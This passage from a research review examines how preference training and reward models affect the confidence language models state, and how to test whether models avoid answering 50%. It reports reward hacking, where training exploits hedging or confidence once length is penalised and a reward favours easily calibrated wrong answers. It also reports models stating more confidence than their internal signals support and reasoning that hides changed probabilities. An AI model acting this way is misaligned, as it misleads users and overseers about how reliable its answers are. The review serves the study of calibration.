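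The correction seems to do little harm elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of the benchmark, was 70.1% both before and after. For the 257 pairs of responses on which the original and corrected reward models disagreed, GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The responses that the corrected models preferred averaged 3.29, against 2.40 for the others, so the effect carries over to ordinary responses that don't use the exact hedge from the training pairs.

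However, the corrected preference depends on which questions the reward model can answer, whereas an honest hedge should depend on which ones the language model can answer. If a small reward model scores a stronger language model, it may reward hedges on questions that the language model can answer. A reward model may also favour confident wording on questions that the language model can't answer. The correction also concerns only whether a single phrase is present, so it can't teach a model to distinguish a 50% chance of being right from a 30% chance.

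In a second test in the same study, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and recorded which label scored highest. They avoided a 0-to-10 scale because some reward models favoured particular numbers. They correlated the preferred label with whether the reward model had picked the right answer, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Reward model | Before | Half correction (α = 0.5) | Full correction (α = 1) |
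|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen-based 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork, Qwen-based 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI, Llama-based 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork, Llama-based 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| OpenAssistant | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The full correction doubled the correlation for one reward model but removed most of it for two others. Their preferred labels already carried useful information, and the correction removed that information along with the bias. A developer would therefore need questions with known answers to choose how strongly to correct each reward model. A higher correlation also does not show that a reward model favours "medium" when it should, because the correlation could rise even if the model only switched between "low" and "high".

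### What happens when a model trains on the corrected score

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models but did not train language models with them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show why that step matters in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model against Skywork's Llama-based reward model, and in some runs subtracted a penalty for long responses from the reward. The penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens (pieces of text), but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right.

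Hedges make responses longer, so a penalty on length discourages them. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this problem is general, because features such as length, hedging and flattery are correlated, and when developers remove one from the reward, training can exploit another more heavily. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. Good results on RewardBench2 therefore can't show that the hedging correction worked. Testing that requires optimising against the corrected reward and measuring what else changes in the responses.

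In the earlier test, a hedge lowered this reward model's accuracy by 27 points. Yet in the runs without a length penalty, 600 steps of training against it did not change average stated confidence. The starting model was a finished chat model whose confidence was already high, so it may have had little room to increase. Even so, training against a reward model that penalises hedges heavily does not always raise the confidence a language model states.

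### Vague answers are not uncertain answers

However, some reward models score vague answers higher than precise ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward models with people on pairs of answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once to touch on many aspects without detail and once to be precise about the most relevant aspect. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, considerably more often than people preferred it, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

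In this study, a vague answer makes many broad claims and supports none of them with specifics. For example, one answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague version lists benefits such as better health and well-being, without expressing any doubt. Hedging is different because it lowers the confidence of a claim that can still be specific, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1947."

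A reward model can favour vague answers and also penalise hedges, because a vague answer sounds confident and is hard to prove wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less for this reason. Under such a reward, a language model could score well by giving safe generalities when it can't answer the question. The user would get neither a definite answer nor a warning that the model was uncertain.

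It is uncertain how much people and reward models differ on vagueness. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge, while crowdworkers judged the other features. The published example of a vague answer is also organised as a series of labelled topics, such as data, evaluation and applications. Reward models in the same study strongly favoured structured answers, so some of their preference for vagueness may be a preference for that layout.

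Bharadwaj and colleagues used extra training data to reduce reward models' preference for vague answers. They took existing pairs in which neither response was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected response vague, and trained the models to prefer the chosen response over this new version. The models then preferred vague answers about 30 points less often, and their disagreement with people fell by about 23 points. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed. This training should lower the reward for generalities, but it doesn't raise the reward for an honest "I don't know".

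### Retraining on high and low scores

Leng and colleagues propose a repair aimed directly at stated confidence, which they call PPO-M. They take an existing reward model and train it further on four versions of each pair, the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r, each with a high score h and a low score l. The loss is

L = −E[ log σ( R(y_c, h) − R(y_c, l) ) + log σ( R(y_r, l) − R(y_r, h) ) ]

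where R also depends on the prompt. The left-hand term rewards high confidence in chosen responses, and the right-hand term rewards low confidence in rejected ones. PPO then runs as usual with the retrained reward model. In the tests on RewardBench, the retrained models preferred low scores on rejected responses, as intended, though they also became less certain that a chosen response should have a high one.

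When the reward model cannot tell whether a response was chosen or rejected, the expected loss is lowest when the reward for the high-confidence version minus the reward for the low-confidence version equals the log odds that the response was chosen, as with the ordinary pairwise loss. If q is the probability that it was chosen, this difference is log(q/(1 − q)), so high and low confidence earn the same reward when q is 0.5. This is fairer than a fixed bonus for confidence. But the loss compares only high confidence with low confidence, so it doesn't determine whether middling confidence should earn more than either.

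The training data don't determine where the retrained reward model places "Confidence: 5" either. Leng and colleagues assigned scores in the same format as in their test, with 7 to 10 as high and 0 to 3 as low, so scores of 4, 5 and 6 never occur and the model has to extrapolate to them.

Evenly balanced cases are also scarce. Where the source datasets included quality ratings, the researchers kept only pairs whose responses differed widely in rating. This was reasonable because a rejected solution to a mathematics problem may reach the same correct answer as the chosen one, and training should not attach low confidence to that answer. But it meant that the reward model was trained mostly on clear cases, with scores far from the middle.

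The DPO version, CDPO, adds the same two comparisons to the ordinary DPO loss and uses the same calibration data. It therefore has the same gap between 3 and 7.

### What PPO-C rewards

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. When a prompt requests a confidence score, the method removes the stated confidence from the response, scores the rest, and computes

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

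Here r̂ is the score without the confidence line, r̄ is a running average of such scores, s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w is 2 in the main experiments. High confidence therefore raises the reward of an above-average response and lowers that of a below-average one. If a model doesn't state its confidence, the method sets s to 0.5, which leaves the reward unchanged.

Suppose a response will beat the average by m with probability q and otherwise fall short by the same m. The expected adjustment is

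w × m × (2q − 1) × (s − 0.5)

This is linear in s, so the best report is 1 when q is above 0.5 and 0 when q is below 0.5. With w = 2, m = 1 and q = 0.6, reporting 0.6 earns an expected 0.04, while reporting 1 earns 0.20. When q is exactly 0.5, every report earns zero on average, so PPO-C does not encourage a model to write 50% even when 50% is right.

The absolute-error penalty has the same fault, and with equal margins the two differ only in scale. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would make q itself the best report. In training, the penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far the stated numbers move. PPO-C therefore need not produce only 0s and 10s, but its reward favours them.

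When the margins are unequal, the best report can be full confidence even if the response will probably be below average. For example, if a response has a 30% chance of beating the average by 4 and a 70% chance of falling short by 1, the expected margin is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. Because this is positive, the best report is full confidence.

A wrong answer can also score above the average. Lamparth and colleagues point out that comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. Responses to one prompt may score higher than responses to another for reasons unrelated to accuracy. PPO-C compares all of them with one running average, so a wrong answer to a prompt with generally high scores can still earn a bonus for confidence.

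Setting w = 2 also means that the quality of a response has no effect on the reward when the model reports zero confidence, because the formula becomes r = r̂ − (r̂ − r̄) = r̄. A bad answer with a confidence of 0 therefore earns as much as an average answer with a confidence of 0.5. With a larger w, worse answers would earn more than better ones at zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates a related failure, in which the reward encourages wrong answers because confidence in them is easy to calibrate. It also gives conditions that prevent this failure.

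### How much of the improvement reaches the middle?

In principle, neither PPO-M nor PPO-C should do much to encourage confidence scores in the middle of the scale, but both reduce expected calibration error. Leng and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on six sets of questions. The table shows results for two of these sets, with the models answering directly. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

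| Model and training | CommonsenseQA: ECE | AUC | Accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PPO | 0.173 | 0.58 | 76.4% | 0.425 | 0.54 | 46.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.56 | 77.1% | 0.399 | 0.58 | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.58 | 77.0% | 0.349 | 0.49 | 44.6% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 0.177 | 0.57 | 76.8% | 0.291 | 0.57 | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B, CDPO | 0.051 | 0.62 | 76.7% | 0.104 | 0.62 | 66.1% |

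Accuracy barely changed on CommonsenseQA and moved only a few points on TruthfulQA. Conversational ability also changed little. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. In PPO-C, a larger w improved calibration but slightly lowered conversation scores. Combining PPO-M with PPO-C brought no further benefit, and calibration error on CommonsenseQA went back up to 0.177.

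For Llama, most of the improvement seems to come from lowering confidence on all answers, right or wrong. PPO-C cut the calibration error on CommonsenseQA by almost three quarters, but stated confidence was no better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, calibration error also fell, but stated confidence became slightly worse than chance at separating them.

TruthfulQA is the more revealing test because the Llama models got slightly less than half of the answers right, so their confidence should have averaged about 45%. Calibration error is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and equals it when a model is overconfident at every confidence level. If these models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 89% after PPO, 87% after PPO-M and 79% after PPO-C. The models trained with the corrected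 methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, would then still have expressed average confidence far above the middle of the scale, although confidence near the middle would have matched their accuracy.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are more extreme. When Llama had to answer without working through the steps, it got about one problem in ten right. The same calculation gives an average confidence of 99% after PPO, 96% after PPO-M and 91% after PPO-C. Calibration error fell from 0.88 with PPO to 0.84 with PPO-M and 0.80 with PPO-C, but a user who saw those confidence levels would still have been badly misled.

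Calibration error can fall even if a model never reports a confidence between 0% and 100%. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 800 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 200. If it always states 100%, its calibration error is 0.22. If it states 100% on the 800 and 0% on the 200, as PPO-C encourages, its stated confidence is more useful and the error falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14.

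The confidence scores that the models wrote also suggest a modest change, shifting slightly downward after PPO-M. Leng and colleagues found that, after answering a TruthfulQA question, the model was most likely to write 10 if trained with PPO and 9 if trained with PPO-M. This improves calibration for an overconfident model, but 9 out of 10 is still far from admitting ignorance.

Larger shifts may be difficult to achieve with reinforcement learning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a model trained on its own responses can learn only from the confidence values that appear in them. If a model almost never writes 5, training has few chances to reinforce it, even if the reward favours that value. PPO-M and PPO-C start from models that rarely use the middle of the scale, and their rewards don't specifically favour it.

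CDPO gives the best evidence of a broader improvement. It raised AUC, lowered calibration error, and spread the stated scores more widely, with noticeably more at the lower levels. Part of the drop in calibration error came from extra training on the chosen and rejected pairs, which alone cut Mistral's error on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.116. The confidence comparisons account for the further fall to 0.051. On SciQ, a set of science questions, calibration error instead rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.097. The wider spread means that the model gives low scores again after CDPO, but it could still write 4 or 6 where 5 was warranted.

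## How can avoidance of 50% be measured?

A model can have a low calibration error and still avoid 50%. After CDPO, for example, stated confidence covered more of the scale, but the calibration figures can't show whether the model writes 5 out of 10 when 5 is right. To find out, an evaluator needs questions to which 50% is certainly the right answer, and has to look at those questions separately. A suitable test has five steps:

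1. Write balanced items, which are yes-or-no questions whose right answer is 50% by construction.
2. Mix them with items whose right answer is another known number, such as 60% or 90%, and with ordinary questions of known difficulty.
3. Ask for the probability of each proposition and, in a separate conversation, for the probability of its negation.
4. Repeat the questions with different wordings, orders of options and response scales.
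5. Give the same questions to copies of the model saved before and after preference training.

### Questions whose right answer is 50%

In the simplest balanced item, the evaluator asks for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. Models have seen this question so often in training that a correct answer shows little more than that they can write "50%". A model might give this answer from memory and still avoid 50% on all other questions.

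Questions with randomly labelled options are harder to answer by rote. The evaluator takes a question that the model can answer, such as "What is the capital of Peru?", and randomly assigns Lima to option A or option B. The model doesn't see the assignment and must give the probability that option A is correct. That probability is 50% even if the model knows that the capital is Lima.

Statements about invented things come closer to testing real ignorance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, used statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are made up. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to produce such names. A program learns which letters tend to follow which in real names and generates new ones. The researchers then check these against the GeoNames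 database of places, web searches and English word lists, and remove any that match a real place or word.

However, a model that knows nothing about Staakess should give Marbate a low probability rather than 50%, because a city could be in any of a great many countries. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) explains the mistake with a book of unknown colour. If red got a probability of 1/2 because the book is either red or not red, black and blue would each get 1/2 by the same argument, and the three would sum to more than 1.

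To balance the item, the evaluator has to supply exactly two alternatives and favour neither, as in "Staakess is in either Marbate or Dorvell. What is the probability that it is in Marbate?" An invented name can still carry a hint. In another of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements, "Alostat" treats "candigemia", which sounds like an infection with the yeast Candida, and a model could reasonably find some drug names more plausible than others for treating it. Randomly shuffling the names between items makes such hints cancel out on average.

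Statements that nobody can check do not necessarily have a 50% chance of being true either. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, used statements such as "her boss has two pets" to keep people's knowledge from affecting how they read phrases like "likely". This suits their purpose, but most bosses presumably do not have exactly two pets, so 50% would be too high.

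Items with known answers other than 50% show whether a model has a gap at 50% or shifts its probabilities more generally. If an urn holds 60 red marbles out of 100, the correct probability of drawing red is 60%, and the evaluator can build similar items across the whole scale. A model that writes 60% for both a fair coin and this urn has a gap at 50%. If it writes 60% for the coin and 75% for the urn, the shift is more general. Including these items also prevents a model from scoring well by writing 50% every time.

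### A worked example

Suppose a model picks one of two equally likely options on each of 200 balanced items and states its confidence in its choice. It writes 60% on 120 items, 70% on 50 and 50% on 30. Its choices have a 50% chance of being right in every group, so its expected calibration error is

0.60 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.11

Suppose the evaluator adds 800 other items on which the model is perfectly calibrated. These items add no error but make up four fifths of the total number, so the pooled error is 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.022. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the model was very well calibrated, although it wrote 50% on fewer than one in six of the items where it should have.

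Pooling can even hide the fault completely. If the model also wrote 60% on 120 items where it was right 70% of the time, its underconfidence on these items would cancel its overconfidence on the other 120. The 240 answers at 60% would then be right 60% of the time, and the 60% bin would show no error.

The Brier score hardly registers the fault, even without pooling. Each misstatement adds the square of its distance from 50% to the expected score, so the mean excess is

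0.60 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.016

The average expected score is therefore 0.266 instead of 0.25.

| Measure | This model | A model that always writes 50% on balanced items |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 50% on the balanced items | 15% | 100% |
| Average stated confidence on the balanced items | 61% | 50% |
| ECE on the balanced items | 0.11 | 0 |
| ECE on all 1,000 items | 0.022 | 0 |
| Mean excess Brier score on the balanced items | 0.016 | 0 |
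| Entropy of the numbers written on the balanced items | 1.35 bits | 0 bits |

These figures use the known 50% chance, and an evaluator should do the same instead of tossing 200 coins and scoring the model on the results. The coins would rarely split exactly 100 to 100, so a model that wrote 50% every time would show an average calibration error of about 0.028 from luck alone, which is more than the pooled error in the example.

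If 200 items all use the same sentence about a coin, the model may write the same number for all of them, and the evaluator will in effect have tested one item 200 times. The uncertainty in the result then depends on how many kinds and wordings of question the test contains.

### What the counts miss

The most direct measure of avoidance is the share of balanced items on which the model writes 50%. A model that writes 50% for everything would score perfectly on this measure, so the evaluator should also report how often the model writes 50% on items that warrant another number.

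Random variation can also lower the share of answers at exactly 50%. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked models to judge the same events repeatedly. The judgments varied most for events with middling probabilities and least near 0 and 1, as people's do. A model with no aversion to 50% might therefore answer a balanced question with 45% on some tries and 50% or 55% on others. Such scatter should peak at 50%, whereas avoidance leaves a dip there. The dip is visible in the distribution of answers but not in their average, because a model that writes 45% half the time and 55% the other half also averages 50%.

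To see that shape, the evaluator has to sample many answers or read the model's probability of writing each number. Evaluators often record only the most likely answer, which can exaggerate small differences. Suppose a model writes "50%" with probability 0.41 and "60%" with probability 0.40 before training, and with probabilities 0.40 and 0.41 afterwards. The recorded answer changes from 50% to 60%, although each probability has changed by only 0.01.

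For ordinary questions, where nobody knows the right probability, an evaluator can compare how often a model answers 50% with how often it answers neighbouring round numbers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, describe this approach for surveys of people, who usually give too many answers of 50%. The excess is the number of 50% answers above what would be expected from the rest of the distribution. The same comparison can reveal a deficit. If a model answers 40% on 90 questions, 60% on 110 and 50% on only 30, the count at 50% is less than a third of the neighbours' average of 100. The neighbours should be 40% and 60% rather than 49% and 51%, since models may favour round numbers whether or not they avoid 50%.

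This comparison assumes that the warranted probabilities vary smoothly around 50%, but a set of questions may contain few evenly balanced cases. It also works only for stated probabilities. Confidence in one's own answer to a yes-or-no question shouldn't fall below 50%, so there should be no lower values to compare with 50%.

Entropy, calculated here from the share of items on which the model writes each number, measures how widely those numbers spread. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes saturation, in which a model's confidence scores fall into a few bins and give the user little information. Low entropy on a varied set of questions indicates saturation. But entropy doesn't depend on which numbers the model writes, so a model that wrote 40% every time it should have written 50%, and never wrote 40% otherwise, would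 have the same entropy as a model with no fault. On balanced items alone, the ideal entropy is zero, but a model that always writes 90% also has zero entropy.

### A proposition and its negation

The probabilities a model assigns to a proposition and its negation should sum to 1. An evaluator can check this without knowing the right answer, so the check also works on forecasts and disputed claims.

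In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether the probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation sum to 1. They used 480 pairs of questions about which of three labels fitted a text. One question in each pair was "Is it true that the label is X?" and the other inserted the word "not". They compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Jev's sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Qwen's differed by 0.122 for the probabilities it stated and by 0.293 for the probabilities it gave to "yes" as the next word.

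On balanced items, the two answers also help to explain a departure from 50%. Let s be the probability a model states for the proposition and n the probability it states for the negation. Then

s = 0.5 + (s + n − 1)/2 + (s − n)/2

The middle term is a bias towards agreeing with whatever the evaluator asks about, and the last is a lean towards one side. Someone who saw only the first answer could not tell these apart:

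| Proposition | Negation | Bias towards agreeing | Lean towards the proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10 points | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 | 10 points |
| 70% | 50% | 10 points | 10 points |

The model in the top row favours neither side, and correcting for its tendency to agree would return its answer to 50%. The model in the middle row satisfies the rule but still gives the wrong answer. A sum of 1 is therefore not evidence that a model can express maximal uncertainty, nor is a wrong sum evidence that it avoids 50%.

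Bias towards agreement is a particular danger with invented facts. Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that when a model knows little about a subject, it treats a claim's presence in the prompt as support for it. In their example, a model gives 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that the same actor was born in 1990. They had Qwen3-8B judge ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. After they adjusted for overlap between the candidates, total confidence was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. Their correction divides each confidence by the total across the competing claims whenever that total exceeds 100%. If the two birth years were the only competing claims, each would get 50%.

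Li, He and Li also controlled for other explanations. They repeated every question to Jev to measure how far the sum would differ from 1 through random variation alone, and found that the actual differences were about five times as large. They repeated the comparison without labels such as "contradiction", because "not a contradiction" is a double negative that a model may misread. They also compared the two systems on pairs where both gave similar probabilities, because the sum can't differ as much from 1 when answers are near 0 or 1.

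The problem is much larger in some models than in others. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested a related rule of probability and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models, and that persistent incoherence on an item was a sign that the answer was wrong. Li, He and Li cite a comparison in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule for a proposition and its negation almost perfectly. For such a model, the check would reveal little about avoidance of 50%, so the evaluator would have to rely on the balanced items.

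### Stated numbers and internal ones

If a model writes 60% for a balanced question, it may be misreporting its uncertainty, or it may really favour one side. Evaluators try to tell which by comparing the stated number with another estimate of the model's uncertainty, which they can take from token probabilities, repeated sampling or the model's activations.

A model's token probabilities are the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text, such as "yes" or "no". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same items. The worst cases were items where the model spread its token probability over several answers, was usually wrong, and still stated high confidence. This is what we would expect if a model were uncertain but failed to express it.

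But the size of the discrepancy depends on the material. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared the two measures on multiple-choice questions in African languages and in English. In the African languages, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two errors were about equal.

Token probability is not a neutral standard either. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the researchers had to divide the raw scores behind GPT-4o's token probabilities by 4.1, a value they chose using a separate set of questions, before the probabilities matched the model's accuracy. On a question with two options, that would lower 98% to 72%. Without such a correction, a model whose stated confidence matches its token probabilities may be overconfident in both.

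For chance events, token probability can fail to measure how likely a model thinks each outcome is. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, told GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model to flip a coin and reply only with the result. Both models answered "heads" every time, with a token probability above 0.99 even when the prompt specified a fair coin. Yet in conversation, the models could describe the correct probabilities for such scenarios. The token probability measures how likely the model is to write "heads" when it has to name a side, and a model can always pick heads without believing that coins always land that way.

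Repeated sampling has the same weakness. An evaluator asks a question many times and takes the share of each answer as the model's probability for it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that models were good at judging whether a set of coin tosses fitted a given probability, but the tosses they produced themselves did not match the probability they were given. The paper calls this a "knowledge-sampling gap".

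The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, varied it for an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. As the temperature rose to about 1.6, the share of samples that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed at about 37% and stated confidence at about 50%. Changing the temperature alone could therefore make the stated confidence look too low or too high compared with the sampling frequency.

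A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations and predicts something from them, such as whether the answer is correct. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes for three models and tested them on forecasts that the probes had not seen:

| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
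| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The forecasting model's stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. When it stated about 75%, it was right only 44% of the time, so the actual chance of being right was close to even for many of its confident forecasts.

The evidence is mixed on whether the models had accurate confidence that they didn't report, as the study's title suggests. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, so the probes could learn the model's usual accuracy from those marks. For the forecasting model, the probe was no better than stated confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A simple correction that replaced "75%" with "44%" might have achieved much of the same improvement without access to the activations. In a mathematics test, applying this kind of correction to the stated confidence of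 a model trained for calibration gave a slightly lower calibration error than the probe did. The two GLM models provide better evidence of unexpressed information, because their probes also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. For GLM-4.7-Flash, however, that advantage was no longer statistically clear once the researchers removed cases where the reasoning had already revealed the answer.

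A probe reading of 0.5 is hard to interpret. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to extract the relevant information. Probes that choose only between true and false can also confidently classify invented facts as one or the other. The researchers found that models represent such statements with a third signal, distinct from those for true and false, so a probe with a separate "neither" category would be a better check on balanced items about invented places.

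None of these estimates is the model's "real" confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence was worse than token probability at identifying right answers, but it helped predict when models would decline to answer, even after controlling for token probability. Both appeared to capture only part of the information in the activations. When the two disagree on an ordinary question, an evaluator can't tell from the disagreement alone which is distorted, but on balanced items the evaluator can compare each with the correct probability of 50%.

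### Does 50% mean even odds or no idea?

Some people also seem to say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, which complicates the test. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys in which people estimated the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The answers showed an unexpected "blip" at 50, which the researchers attributed to this use of the phrase. The blip vanished when respondents could choose from a scale with explicit options.

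Later surveys support this explanation. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012, *Measuring risk perceptions*) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. Those who answered 50% were more likely than others to say that they didn't know the chances. In the 2018 survey, 5,366 Dutch adults answered health questions by typing a number or by clicking on a line from 0% to 100%. Using the line reduced the share of 50% answers by 10 percentage points. Part of that drop arose because the line recorded decimals, but 4 points remained after the researchers rounded every answer to a whole number. Answers on the line were at least as closely related to people's health and behaviour as typed ones, so the drop in 50s did not make the answers less accurate.

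A model trained on human writing may have learned to use "fifty-fifty" both for a probability of 50% and for not knowing. If so, giving fewer 50s after preference training is not necessarily a fault. For example, a model that used to write 50% for rare diseases when it had no idea of the risk has improved if it now gives a low and roughly correct number. *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) treats the surplus of 50s in human surveys similarly, redistributing it over other probabilities. For models, the evaluator should report the share of 50% answers separately for fair coins, invented facts and questions where 50% is wrong.

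A follow-up question could help show what a particular 50% means. Half of the Dutch respondents had to explain some of their answers by choosing from two versions of "a relatively good estimate", "no idea about the chances" and "no one can know the chances". An evaluator can give a model the same options, but its explanation may be unreliable. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from a forecaster's prompt and found 460 cases where this clearly changed the stated probability. In 107 of them, the written reasoning showed no change.

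A model's response to new evidence provides a test that does not depend on explanations. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of a belief, its current prediction, from its weight, the number of new observations it is worth. If all biases of a coin are equally likely before any tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is 50% both after one head in two tosses and after twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the first probability to 60% but the second only to about 51%.

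To measure weight, the researchers gave models different earlier evidence and then the same m new tosses. They estimated how strongly the final answer depended on the old proportion of heads (a) and on the new one (S), and calculated

w = m × a / S

If the old evidence counts four times as much as sixteen new tosses, it is equivalent to 16 × 4 = 64 tosses. An ideal reasoner would give 64 earlier tosses that weight whether it saw the full sequence or only the totals. Nine open-weight models treated 64 earlier tosses as equivalent to between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed them, and to between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. When the models first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning, they treated the 64 tosses as equivalent to between 58 and 67 in either form.

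Two models can both write 50% and respond very differently to the next piece of evidence, and a model's response can depend on the format of the evidence as well as its amount. A test of avoidance should therefore include balanced items with little evidence and balanced items with a lot, in more than one format. If a model writes 50% after twenty heads in forty tosses but 60% after one head in two, it can express even odds but does not when it has little evidence.

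### Scales without a midpoint

All of this requires a scale that lets the model answer 50%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses ten verbal classes, none of which means even chances. On balanced yes-or-no items, a model that would honestly answer 50% would have to choose "Less than even" or "Better than even". A model that always moves its answer to 45% or 55% would have to choose between the same two classes, so the two models' recorded answers could be identical.

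The share of 50% answers would be zero for every model before and after preference training, so a comparison would show no change even if training had removed every honest 50%. If the evaluator recorded each class as its central value, 0.45 or 0.55, the scale alone would also give the honest model a calibration error of 0.05. Averaging wouldn't help, since both models could choose the two middle classes equally often.

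The scale in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids this problem. It has thirteen expressions, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", with "About Even" in the middle. Numerical scales can have the same problem. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, which a model limited to whole numbers can't choose. A scale from 0 to 10 avoids this because its midpoint is 5.

Verbal scales also leave the evaluator to decide what number each phrase stands for. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines earlier studies of how people interpret such phrases, and gives averages of 0.58 for "better than even" and 0.44 for "not quite even". Some phrases have no useful average. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%, so an evaluator who counted every "possible" as maximal uncertainty would often be wrong. Having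 a model convert the phrases to numbers is also risky, because Belem and colleagues found that whether a statement is true affects the numbers models assign far more than the numbers people assign. To test whether a model will write 50%, an evaluator should include a numerical scale that allows that answer.

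## Does preference training move stated confidence away from the middle?

The idea that preference training damages calibration comes from studies of token probabilities, which researchers examined before they looked closely at the confidence numbers chatbots write. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that large pretrained models could give well-calibrated probabilities. They also looked briefly at models trained with RLHF, whose probabilities seemed less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then included a chart that became the standard evidence for the idea. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely, but the finished model's did not. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report for the claim that instruction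 tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

The calibration chart can make a model look overconfident when it is only picking the likelier answer. If a model has to answer "yes" or "no" and "yes" has a 60% chance of being right, the sensible policy is to answer "yes" every time, which the chart shows as 100% confidence with 60% accuracy. The model has chosen an answer, as the models that answered "heads" on every coin flip did, but it may be no surer than before that "yes" is true.

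Pretraining and reward training differ in exactly this respect. Let p be the chance that "yes" is right and q the probability that the model writes it. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative log of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the right answer comes next, the expected penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = p, so this is a proper scoring rule. If training instead gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

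pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

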